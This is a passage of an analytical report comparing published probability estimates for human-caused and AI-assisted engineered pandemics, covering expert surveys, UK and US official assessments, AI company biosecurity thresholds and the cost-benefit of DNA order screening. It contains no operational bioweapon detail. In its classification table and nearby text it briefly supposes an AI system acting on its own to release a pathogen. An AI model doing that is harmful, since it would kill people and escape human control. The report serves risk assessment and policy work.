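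No published study appears to have estimated AI's share of extinction risk from engineered pandemics. Righetti and the 2025 survey estimated AI's effect only on epidemics with far lower death thresholds. In his 2024 talk, Ord said only that language models speed up the existing spread of biotechnology to more people and will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities.

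Shares can also add up to more than 100%. If an attack needed both a chatbot's advice and an unscreened order of DNA to succeed, removing either would have prevented it, so each has a share of 100%. A large share for AI therefore doesn't mean that other causes have small shares.

### Lists that count AI and pandemics separately

Most lists of extinction risks list pandemics and AI separately. The 2008 survey had separate questions on engineered pandemics (2%) and deaths from superintelligent AI (5%). Pamlin and Armstrong have separate entries for pandemics, synthetic biology and AI, and Ord gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that humans fail to control. As in the 2022 tournament, a disaster involving both AI and a pandemic could count under either.

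| Route to disaster | Pandemic entry | AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| A person releases an engineered pathogen without AI | Yes | No |
| A person does so with a chatbot's help | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| An AI system acting on its own causes a pandemic | Probably | Yes |

Ord's wording makes it fairly clear how to classify a pandemic caused by terrorists using a chatbot. His AI entry covers systems that escape human control, and he discusses bioterrorists' use of language models as a pandemic risk. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses the term "AI disasters", which could include such attacks. An AI system that releases a pathogen itself is harder to classify. The tournament's definition of a non-state actor, as given by Williams, covers people and organisations and doesn't mention AI systems.

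If a third of Ord's pandemic risk came from AI systems acting on their own, and he counted it under both pandemics and AI, his two entries would add up to 13.3% but the true total would be 12.2%. If he instead left the same amount of risk out of both entries, because it seemed to belong in the other, the true total would be 14.4%. Either error would be small relative to the total, but would equal a third or more of the pandemic estimate.

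A survey could avoid this by asking forecasters for the total chance of extinction from any pathogen and how it divides among three categories that can't overlap: disasters with no AI involvement, disasters in which people used AI, and disasters that an AI system caused on its own. These categories still wouldn't give AI's share of the risk, because some people who used AI would have succeeded without it. The survey would also have to ask how likely the same disasters would be if AI had stopped improving.

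## How governments, international panels and AI companies state the likelihood

None of the extinction estimates above came from a government. Officials publish judgements about the likelihood of biological attack, but usually in words such as "remote chance" or "probably". The British and American governments have each assigned percentage ranges to such words, so readers can compare some official statements with the survey and model results. But most official statements about AI and biology use words that neither government has defined.

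### Words with numbers attached

British analysts use the seven-term "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). American analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
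|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

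The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look too precise. It also warns analysts against saying that something "might happen", which sounds like a judgement but isn't one. Neither scale includes "may", "might" or "could". In a 1960s survey published by the CIA, analysts most often took "may" to mean a 50% chance and "some slight chance" to mean 10%.

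The British and American scales for stating likelihood suit questions like whether a government will fall this year. They are nearly useless for biological catastrophe, because almost every estimate belongs in the lowest category or below it. The expert medians of 0.3% and 1.5% a year both count as a "remote chance" on the British scale, and the American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.3%. An official could therefore use the same wording even after learning that AI had made an epidemic five times as likely.

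A commentator in The Cipher Brief wants to replace the seven American categories with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That is a fair point about the middle of the scale, but at the bottom the important distinctions are between 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%, and a coarser scale would not help with those.

Both governments also ask analysts to state their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, the rigour of their analysis and how fast the situation is changing. The American directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Most estimates of AI-enabled epidemics would fit the description "a remote chance, with low confidence" fairly well, which would let officials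 know that the estimate could change quickly.

### Britain's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment, uses a scale better suited to rare events. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate the chance that it happens at least once within two years for attacks, or five years for accidents and natural hazards. They put that chance into one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

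To estimate the likelihood of an attack, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, then combine all three into one percentage. Readers see only the band that percentage falls in. If terrorists lost interest in biological weapons while AI made the weapons easier to build, the two changes could cancel out and leave the percentage the same.

According to an older description of the method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the classified assessment, although other credible evidence can also qualify it. That is 0.002% over two years, so even the lowest band covers a hundredfold range.

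The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the UK government put the chance of a larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack at 1–5% and rated its impact as catastrophic. The government lists no change to the CBRN entry between the 2023 and 2025 editions of its National Risk Register. The estimate covers two years, so it is equivalent to about 0.5–2.5% a year. The 1–5% figure is one of the few official percentages that cover biological attack, but it combines four kinds of weapon.

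The UK government published the latest edition of its National Risk Register in July 2026. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes CBRN attacks among the most significant risks, and gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance over five years, or about 1–5.6% a year. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report states that biological risks "regularly top" the register. Pandemics, rather than attacks, are the main reason. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) notes that a pandemic was the most likely catastrophic risk in the 2025 edition, ahead of a large CBRN attack. The register has a separate entry for accidental laboratory releases, so it has no single figure for human-caused epidemics.

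The register can describe the same probability in two different ways. The 2026 guide calls a 5–25% chance "High", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* shows the same edition calling a cyber attack with that chance "highly unlikely". "High" compares the risk with others in the register, while "highly unlikely" comes from the yardstick, so someone who saw only the words would get opposite impressions.

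Other British statements compare the threat with other kinds of attack but give no probability. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, a web page for an earlier edition, says terrorists, hostile states and criminals are still interested in CBRN weapons. It says terrorists are more likely to use knives, vehicles or home-made explosives, but that a CBRN attack "cannot be ruled out". A UK government news story about an emergency exercise calls an attack with CBRN materials or explosives "significantly less likely than a conventional attack". This wording is consistent with an annual chance of either 0.01% or 5%.

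AI has no likelihood score of its own. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that the 2025 register treats AI as a "chronic risk", a long-term pressure rather than a single event. The government assesses such risks by a separate method. Officials responsible for each sudden risk must also show how AI affects it, but the only example in the 2026 guide is cyber attack. Any effect of AI on biological attack is therefore hidden inside the CBRN score, where a rise in likelihood from 1.1% to 4.9% wouldn't change the band.

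The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction of future events". That description fits the register's worst-case scenarios, which nobody expects to unfold exactly as written, but its likelihood scores are forecasts.

### What American intelligence agencies say

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses on the coming year. The agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to make and use traditional pathogens and toxins, where "probably" means 55–80% on the directive's scale. They write that most states with chemical or biological programmes developed the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings, and that Iran, before this year's war with the United States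 and Israel, had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes.

The assessment gives no probability of a biological attack. Its closest statement is that Russia "probably" will keep to the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its war in Ukraine changes significantly. On the assessment's probability scale, "probably" leaves a 20–45% chance that Russia breaks the norm. The agencies more likely used the word in its everyday sense, since a risk that high would be the most alarming claim in the document. Even "almost certainly" would leave a 1–5% chance, the smallest the scale can express.

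The agencies think the most likely terrorist attack in the United States is by a lone offender already in the country, and their examples include a vehicle attack. The terrorism section doesn't mention biological weapons, although Righetti expects AI to make the most difference for lone offenders. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a major subtheme of the assessment, but the agencies never connect AI with biology. They mention AI's potential to help design weapons in general, and write separately that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" or to accidental releases.

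The sentence about novel biological threats gives neither a likelihood nor a date, but this may not mean that the agencies think the risk is small. They offer further information in classified settings, and they may hold a view that they don't publish. Under the directive, though, analysts are supposed to address the likelihood and timing of an outcome, and not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

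### Reports on AI and biology

Four official or expert reports discuss AI and biological weapons more directly. The UK government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* in October 2023. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in 2024, as a presidential order required. The US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. A large international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

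| Report | Capability | Intent | Likelihood of a biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, to 2025 | AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about weapons | Treats terrorists as potential users of AI | None given |
| DHS, 2024 | AI may make attacks easier to carry out | Not estimated | May change over time, with no figure |
| National Academies, 2025 | Existing biological tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, but not a new virus | Not estimated | None given |
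| International report, 2026 | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | Not estimated | None given |

All four cover capability much more than intent, probably because researchers can test a model but have little evidence on who would misuse it. The chance of an attack depends on both, as in Righetti's model. Even if AI gives expert-level instructions, readers can't work out that chance without an estimate of how many people would try.

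The British report comes closest to a forecast. It judged that terrorists' dependence on physical supplies would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to using generative AI for sophisticated attacks up to 2025. On the yardstick, that means at least a 95% chance. The prediction seems to have been right, but it was cautious, because supplies could remain an obstacle even if one group overcame it.

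The 2026 international report is more guarded. The panel wrote that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 after they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. It also found it hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold attackers back. That assessment is fair, because participants in the 2025 laboratory trial were given materials, so the trial couldn't measure this obstacle.

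### What the companies' thresholds claim

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. The framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Both figures are well below the 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion that Parry and colleagues used, so someone with the same beliefs about attackers would give severe harm a higher probability than the survey's 0.3%.

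Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups to develop new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High level and to the scenario Righetti modelled. CB-2 concerns the kind of disaster that accounts for most expected deaths, and there is hardly any evidence about it.

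OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5 the next month, describing both steps as precautions. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was also a precaution, because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the equivalent of CB-1. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had still not reached CB-2.

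These classifications are decisions about safeguards. If a company thinks that releasing a dangerous model without protections would do 100 times as much harm as protecting a harmless one, it should add protections whenever it sees more than about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The public learns that the company's estimate was above the cut-off, but not what the cut-off was or how far the estimate exceeded it.

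The same "can't rule out" announcement can cover very different levels of risk. Righetti's model puts the annual risk at 0.15% without the dangerous ability and about 1.05% with it. If "can't rule out" means a 10% chance that an AI model has the ability, the average risk is 0.24%. If it means a 90% chance, the average risk is 0.96%, four times as high.

A classification also triggers protections, which should lower the risk. A model that a company rates High and guards well could be less dangerous than a slightly weaker one that anybody can download. The number of models above a threshold is therefore a poor measure of how the risk is changing. The twofold threshold in Anthropic's protocol-writing trial is quantitative, but it measures how much a model helps with a task, not the chance of an attack.

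### Could any of these statements be wrong?

Statements containing "may", "could" or "cannot be ruled out" are almost impossible to refute. DHS's claim that AI may change the likelihood of an attack would be consistent with an attack next week or with none for a century. Such statements can still be useful as prompts to pay attention, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the risk is high.

Claims about capability can be wrong. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but investigators found none after the invasion. It took a war to settle that question, whereas a trial with volunteers can test a company's claim about how much its AI helps novices. The 2025 trial came close to such a test because its internet-only group resembled OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but the trial was too small to rule out meaningful help from AI.

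The British CBRN score is a real forecast, but it would take a long time to check. Even if the true chance were at the top of the band, 5% every two years, it would take about 117 years without an attack to cast doubt on the score at the usual 5% significance level. The register as a whole is easier to check. If 20 of its 87 standalone risks were in the 5–25% band, one to five of them should happen within their assessment periods. Someone would have to decide whether each real event was severe enough to match its worst-case scenario, but the government could publish the results with every new edition.

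The British score doesn't contradict the expert survey. An epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would probably reach Britain wherever it began. If the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year is right, such epidemics can account for at most 60% of the likelihood at the bottom of the British band (0.5% a year) and 12% at the top (2.5%). The rest would have to come from chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks, or from biological attacks that don't spread widely, which is plausible.

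The score is harder to reconcile with history. Suppose 20 countries have faced the same risk as Britain over the past 25 years. At the bottom of the band, the chance that none of them suffered a catastrophic attack would be 0.99^250, or about 8%. At the top, it would be about 3 in a million. No terrorist attack on that scale with any of the four kinds of weapon has happened anywhere in that time. Britain may be an unusually attractive target, or the threat may have grown recently. Officials probably also lean towards caution, because the register exists to make people prepare. If so, the British percentage has the same weakness as the companies' classifications, because it mixes a judgement about what will happen with one about how much to prepare.

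## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Converted to annual chances, the published estimates range from 4.6% to one in 60 million, a factor of almost three million. Much of this spread exists because the estimates are for different events. The table lists the main estimates, from the broadest outcomes to the most extreme.

| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Actors | AI assumption | Per year |
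|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from cyberattacks or weapons | To 2030 | Any | Business as usual | 4.6% |
| UK risk register | Larger-scale CBRN attack | Two years | Terrorists and other attackers | Not stated separately | 0.5–2.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Any human cause | Expected progress; or a model matches top virologists | 0.3%; or 1.5% |
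| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | Any human cause | Expected progress | 0.2% |
| Righetti | Over 10,000 deaths | One year | Up to five people | Below his thresholds; or AI coaches attackers | 0.15%; or 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Over 10,000 deaths | One year | Up to five people | As above | 0.1%; or 0.6% |
| 2022 tournament, biorisk experts | 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | Any, engineered pathogen | None specified | 0.039% |
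| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | Any, engineered pathogen | None specified | 0.010% |
| Ord | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | Any, engineered pandemic | His overall view | 0.034% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | To 2100 | Any, engineered pandemic | None specified | 0.022% |
| 2022 tournament, biorisk experts | Extinction | To 2100 | Any, engineered pathogen | None specified | 0.013% |
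| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | Any, engineered pathogen | None specified | 0.00013% |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | Any | None specified | 0.0001% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory model | Extinction or permanent collapse | One year | Laboratory accidents and misuse | None | 0.0000017–0.00008% |

The two highest figures cover far more than biology. Without them, the medians for a human-caused epidemic range from 0.1% to 0.3% a year if no special AI ability is assumed, and from 0.6% to 1.5% if AI gains the ability that each study specifies. These estimates agree closely for an event without a clear precedent, but the same people contributed to several of them. Righetti co-wrote the survey that gave 0.3%, and his reviewers read his reasoning before giving their own estimates.

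The estimates of extinction or permanent collapse still differ 20,000-fold after being converted to the same period. Even for extinction alone by 2100, the median estimate at the 2008 conference was about 170 times the superforecasters' median.

Medians also hide most of the disagreement about smaller epidemics. In the 77-person survey, the lower and upper quartiles of the answers to one question were 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold difference. Because respondents all answered the same question, converting units or scope cannot reduce this gap.

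### How modest uncertainties multiply

Suppose the chance of an epidemic is the product of three independent factors, and an analyst knows each only to within ten times either way. On a scale of tenfold steps, each factor's range extends one step above and one step below its central value. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, their squares add, so the product's range extends

√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73 steps, and 10^1.73 ≈ 54.

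The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction, so the top of its range is about 2,900 times the bottom. Multiplying the three extremes would give a factor of 1,000 either way, but independent errors seldom all fall in the same direction.

People who disagree about one factor often disagree in the same direction about the others, since someone who doubts that novices can make a virus may also doubt that anyone wants to. If two people differ sixfold on each of three factors, and one always gives the higher estimate, their final estimates differ 216-fold. That is about the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles in the 77-person survey, so a gap that large can arise without anyone holding extreme views.

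Righetti's reviewers became less certain as the chain of factors got longer. Their typical 90% range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

The same arithmetic shows how much it would help to have better evidence on each factor. With Righetti's ranges for science graduates, the chance of an epidemic is uncertain by a factor of about 26 in either direction. The table shows how much uncertainty would remain if researchers knew one factor exactly.

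| Factor known exactly | Remaining uncertainty, either way |
|---|---|
| None | 26 times |
| Number of people | 24 times |
| Chance of escalation | 24 times |
| Operational success | 22 times |
| Laboratory success | 15 times |
| Attempt rate | 10 times |

These are one analyst's ranges, and his range for escalation is probably too narrow, given how sharply his sources disagreed about it.

### Whether anyone would try

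Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, starts instead from how rare terrorism is. He told the magazine that most people are busy and don't want to commit it.

Almost nobody wants to carry out a biological attack, but estimates of the exact fraction can differ by orders of magnitude. Righetti's model has 200 million adults without science degrees. At his rate of 0.01 attempts per million people a year, two of them would try each year. At 0.00002 per million, the bottom of his range for how often people act on extreme beliefs, one would try every 250 years.

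Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed called the motive exceptionally rare, though several thought an attempt could be a once-in-a-generation event. Most terrorists want attention or a political result, and a contagious disease would also kill their own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. But someone acting alone has fewer allies to protect, and a few ideologies favour human extinction. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are evidence for both views, because al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan because of its scale and complexity, but then carried it out.

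The best evidence would be police and intelligence files on people who began an attempt and gave up, or whom the authorities caught early. Even governments may lack a full count. Righetti notes that American state and local police have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they foil. The files would have to stay secret, but governments could safely publish annual totals. They would need a clear rule for what counts as an attempt, because including people who only talked about one would make the count much too high.

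### How much hands-on skill limits novices

Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, lists as an open question how much of the barrier to a biological attack is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. Many of the forecasts depend on the answer, because AI mainly helps with knowledge. Someone who thinks knowledge is the main barrier will expect AI to make many more people capable of an attack, while someone who thinks it is skill will expect little change until AI can teach that too.

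In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called the existing studies nascent and often speculative. The 2025 trial of novices supplied better evidence. Most of the forecasters thought success at the trial's tasks was strongly linked to the ability to complete the longer project of making an influenza virus. After seeing the results, they cut their forecasts of novices making the virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. Similarly, when they imagined a trial in which novices' success rose tenfold, from 5% to 50%, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only about fourfold. They evidently think that much of what prevents an epidemic lies outside the laboratory.

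The range of their outbreak forecasts also narrowed notably. This is encouraging, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so they may simply have moved towards the group. A survey could separate the two effects by showing half of the respondents only the results.

Skill is the cause of disagreement that researchers can reduce most easily in public, because further trials could publish success rates without the methods.

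### Whether a released pathogen would spread

Righetti's survey respondents disagreed about whether a suitable pathogen exists partly because the question was unclear. Some who answered above 95% cited viruses that caused past pandemics but wouldn't necessarily cause another one today. Others weren't sure whether to account for public health measures. Rewording the question would take little effort and would remove this part of the disagreement.

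The rest of the disagreement is scientific. Researchers can't reliably predict from animal studies how well a virus would spread between people. Jetelina adds that viruses tend to be highly lethal or highly contagious, but not both, because a virus that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread. This is a better argument against extinction than against an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, since COVID-19 killed millions of people even though it killed only a small share of those it infected.

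Direct evidence on this factor would be the most dangerous to publish. Righetti offers his withheld details only to some decision-makers, and outsiders would have to trust a vetted panel's answer. Historical evidence is safer to publish. Some of his interviewees said the estimate should depend on whether the 1977 flu and other suspected leaks came from laboratories, which historians could investigate openly.

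### How to treat an event that has never happened

Even the base rate of zero that most tournament teams used for biological weapons can be disputed. Williams mentions a theory that the siege of Caffa in 1346 helped start the Black Death by bringing plague to Europe. If this were true, biological warfare would already have killed many millions, but it is unlikely according to several historical studies.

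In the tournament, a panel would estimate the chance that a disputed outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event. If the 1977 flu counted as 0.3 of an epidemic in the past 50 years, Laplace's rule would give 2.5% a year, compared with 1.9% for no epidemics and 3.8% for one. Counting fractions of events means forecasters don't have to choose between zero and one, but the result still depends heavily on the imaginary event that Laplace's method adds.

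CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and that a single probability often expresses ignorance poorly. For example, suppose one face of a die certainly has a star, three others might, and two don't. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up might say 1/6, while someone asked how plausible a star is might say 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both numbers, which mathematicians call belief and plausibility.

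Some of the dispute about epidemic risk comes from people reporting different parts of the same range. Fifty years of attacks contain no direct evidence that terrorists can cause an epidemic, but that record alone can't rule out an annual risk of up to about 6%. A sceptic may report a number near 0% and a worried person one nearer 6%, without disagreeing about any fact. A range this wide could justify spending nothing or spending a great deal, so an official with a budget still has to decide which part of it to act on.

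Survival to 2100 would hardly show whose forecasts were right, as Astral Codex Ten says of the tournament's AI forecasts. For engineered pathogens, it would favour the superforecasters' 0.01% over the experts' 1% by a factor of only 1.01. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* suggests asking about things that change sooner, such as the share of DNA companies that screen their orders, the number of virology graduates and AI's progress in understanding biology. These figures could all be public, but they would show only whether the conditions for an attack were becoming more common.

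### Who answers, and how organisers pool the answers

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both ranked biology below nuclear war and AI as a cause of catastrophe and of extinction. Their median forecasts of the number of countries thought to have biological weapons programmes by 2050 were also close, at 7 and 10.5. But their forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens differed a hundredfold. Since the groups largely agreed on the ranking and on a fairly concrete question, this gap may come mostly from how they use tiny probabilities, which has little to do with biology.

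Estimates also vary with the method used to average individual forecasts. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* applied four common averaging methods to the tournament's extinction questions, none of which was about pathogens. The highest average was 12 times the lowest for human extinction from any cause, and 179 times the lowest for extinction from natural causes other than disease. Both ratios exclude answers of exactly zero.

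For epidemics with 100,000 deaths, these effects are probably smaller than the uncertainty about attempts or skill. For extinction, they may be the largest factor. They are also the easiest to reduce. Organisers could publish every answer anonymously and recruit random members of a professional society instead of asking for volunteers. Neither step would reveal anything useful to an attacker.

### Would one epidemic in nine end civilisation?

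The 2025 survey put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. At that rate, Ord's estimate implies that about one in nine such epidemics would be existential catastrophes. The tournament experts' forecast implies that one in 23 would cause extinction, and the superforecasters' forecast implies one in 2,300.

Few of the people behind the 0.3% estimate would accept one in nine. Righetti reports that survey respondents, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies. If the death toll follows a lognormal distribution, his own range for it implies about a 1 in 2.5 million chance that an epidemic would kill more than a billion people. He was modelling small groups using known pathogens, so this result is little guide to the risk from a state programme,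 but it shows how far apart the two views of the likely death toll are.

Someone who shares Ord's view could reasonably reply that the 0.3% is for 2028 and his estimate is for a century. If the annual chance of an epidemic averaged 1.5% over that century, only one in 44 epidemics would have to be existential to match his estimate. That average implies a 78% chance of at least one human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in the century. The reply also requires believing that later attackers will be much more capable, or much more intent on killing everyone, than the ones Righetti describes. Someone could believe all of this, but the two published numbers don't support it.

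### What eight weeks of argument changed

The clearest evidence on whether discussion can close such gaps comes from AI risk, where two opposed groups barely converged after weeks of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the exercise, which ran in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the 11 worried participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views.

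The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170. Many participants said the arguments weren't why they changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. But the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant only 31, so the test was less thorough for the worried side. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either. Resolving one of the best cruxes (questions whose answers should narrow the disagreement) would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

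The groups' long-term forecasts were much closer. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether disaster would happen was about timing, since the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

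The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight. A commenter on the summary objected that this may not be a difference in outlook, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. That seems a fair account of the debate about engineered pandemics too. It also explains why the worried side in that debate treats a six-factor model as a way to organise evidence, while sceptics see a long chain of guesses.

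The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities would change their minds, and one of the strongest cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find such abilities. In biology, laboratory trials can partly fill this role by testing skill. They can't test whether anyone would use that skill to kill, or whether a few thousand people would survive an engineered pandemic. Disagreement about survival accounts for most of the tournament's gap on extinction.

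## What prevention is estimated to be worth

Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention before anyone settles these disputes. Cost-benefit analysis lets them compare a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic with the price of achieving it. The yearly benefit of a measure is

benefit = reduction in annual probability × harm per event × value per unit of harm,

and the measure is worthwhile if this exceeds its yearly cost. The disputed forecasts enter through the probability, but the harm per event can change the answer just as much.

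The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening would together cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would avert at least 0.85% × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year. US agencies value an averted death at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to avert one expected death. At that value, the measures are worth at least $8.5 billion a year.

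Righetti's figure is much larger. He estimates that AI able to coach attackers would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. His range is $10 billion to $1 trillion, excluding illness and economic damage.

The changes in probability are almost identical, at 0.9 percentage points in Righetti's estimate and 0.85 in the survey. Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates comes from deaths per epidemic. Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths implies about 1.3 million per epidemic, 13 times the survey's minimum. With that many deaths per epidemic, the survey's reduction would also be worth about $100 billion.

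Both figures need adjusting before anyone compares them with a budget. Righetti's figure is all the harm that AI would add, so even a perfect safeguard could save no more than that. It is also a difference between two medians, and the average increase is probably about four times as large. But he applies an American value to deaths worldwide. At an illustrative $3 million per death, the $100 billion would fall to $36 billion.

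### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In December 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience analysed a policy of mandatory DNA order screening for Britain. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) report in *Competitive Compliance* that the centre estimated about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar return in the United States. A British minister said in a parliamentary answer that the centre had been invited to present the analysis to officials and their advisers (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

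RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) adapts the British model, so the two studies aren't independent. RAND compares voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research grants, and a legal mandate. It ran the model 1,000 times, varying more than 200 uncertain inputs. The table gives yearly averages over ten years, with the middle 90% of results in brackets.

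| Policy | Attacks stopped | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 1% | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million (−40 to 720) |
| Condition of EU grants | 6% | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million (−70 to 3,250) |
| Legal mandate | 35% | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion (−0.4 to 14) |

RAND's summary gives €4.6 billion as the mandate's average yearly net benefit, but the detailed results give that figure for 2036 alone. The mandate returns about €6 for every €1 spent, and costs exceed benefits in about 7% of simulations.

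Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. RAND estimates a 1% chance of one in 2027, citing the 1.5% from the survey by Williams and colleagues. But that 1.5% was for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed about 15 million people by the World Health Organization's estimate. The 1.5% also applied only if AI matched top virologists, and AI with that ability gave novices little help in the 2025 laboratory trial.

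RAND then assigns roughly half of the risk to accidents, or about 0.5% a year. That is more than the 0.3% that the experts gave to all human causes before assuming any AI ability. Accidents account for €1.8 billion of the mandate's €4.1 billion benefit. If accidents caused a third of the experts' 0.3%, that part of the benefit would fall to roughly €0.4 billion.

RAND notes that Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the study. That is a reason to check the inputs, which is fairly easy because RAND explains its calculations and offers the full spreadsheet on request.

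### What screening costs, and where attackers go

Lost research is the mandate's largest cost, at about €310 million a year. Companies that screen voluntarily reject fewer than 0.001% of orders by mistake. RAND expects legal liability to make them more cautious, which would raise the rate to between 0.01% and 0.11%. It also expects researchers in the EU to place 0.6% fewer orders, because some will fear legal trouble, drop a project or move abroad. Each lost order costs the EU an average of €1,000. This includes a share of the long-run value of biological research, which RAND, drawing on Clancy's work, puts at 50 to 300 times what the research costs.

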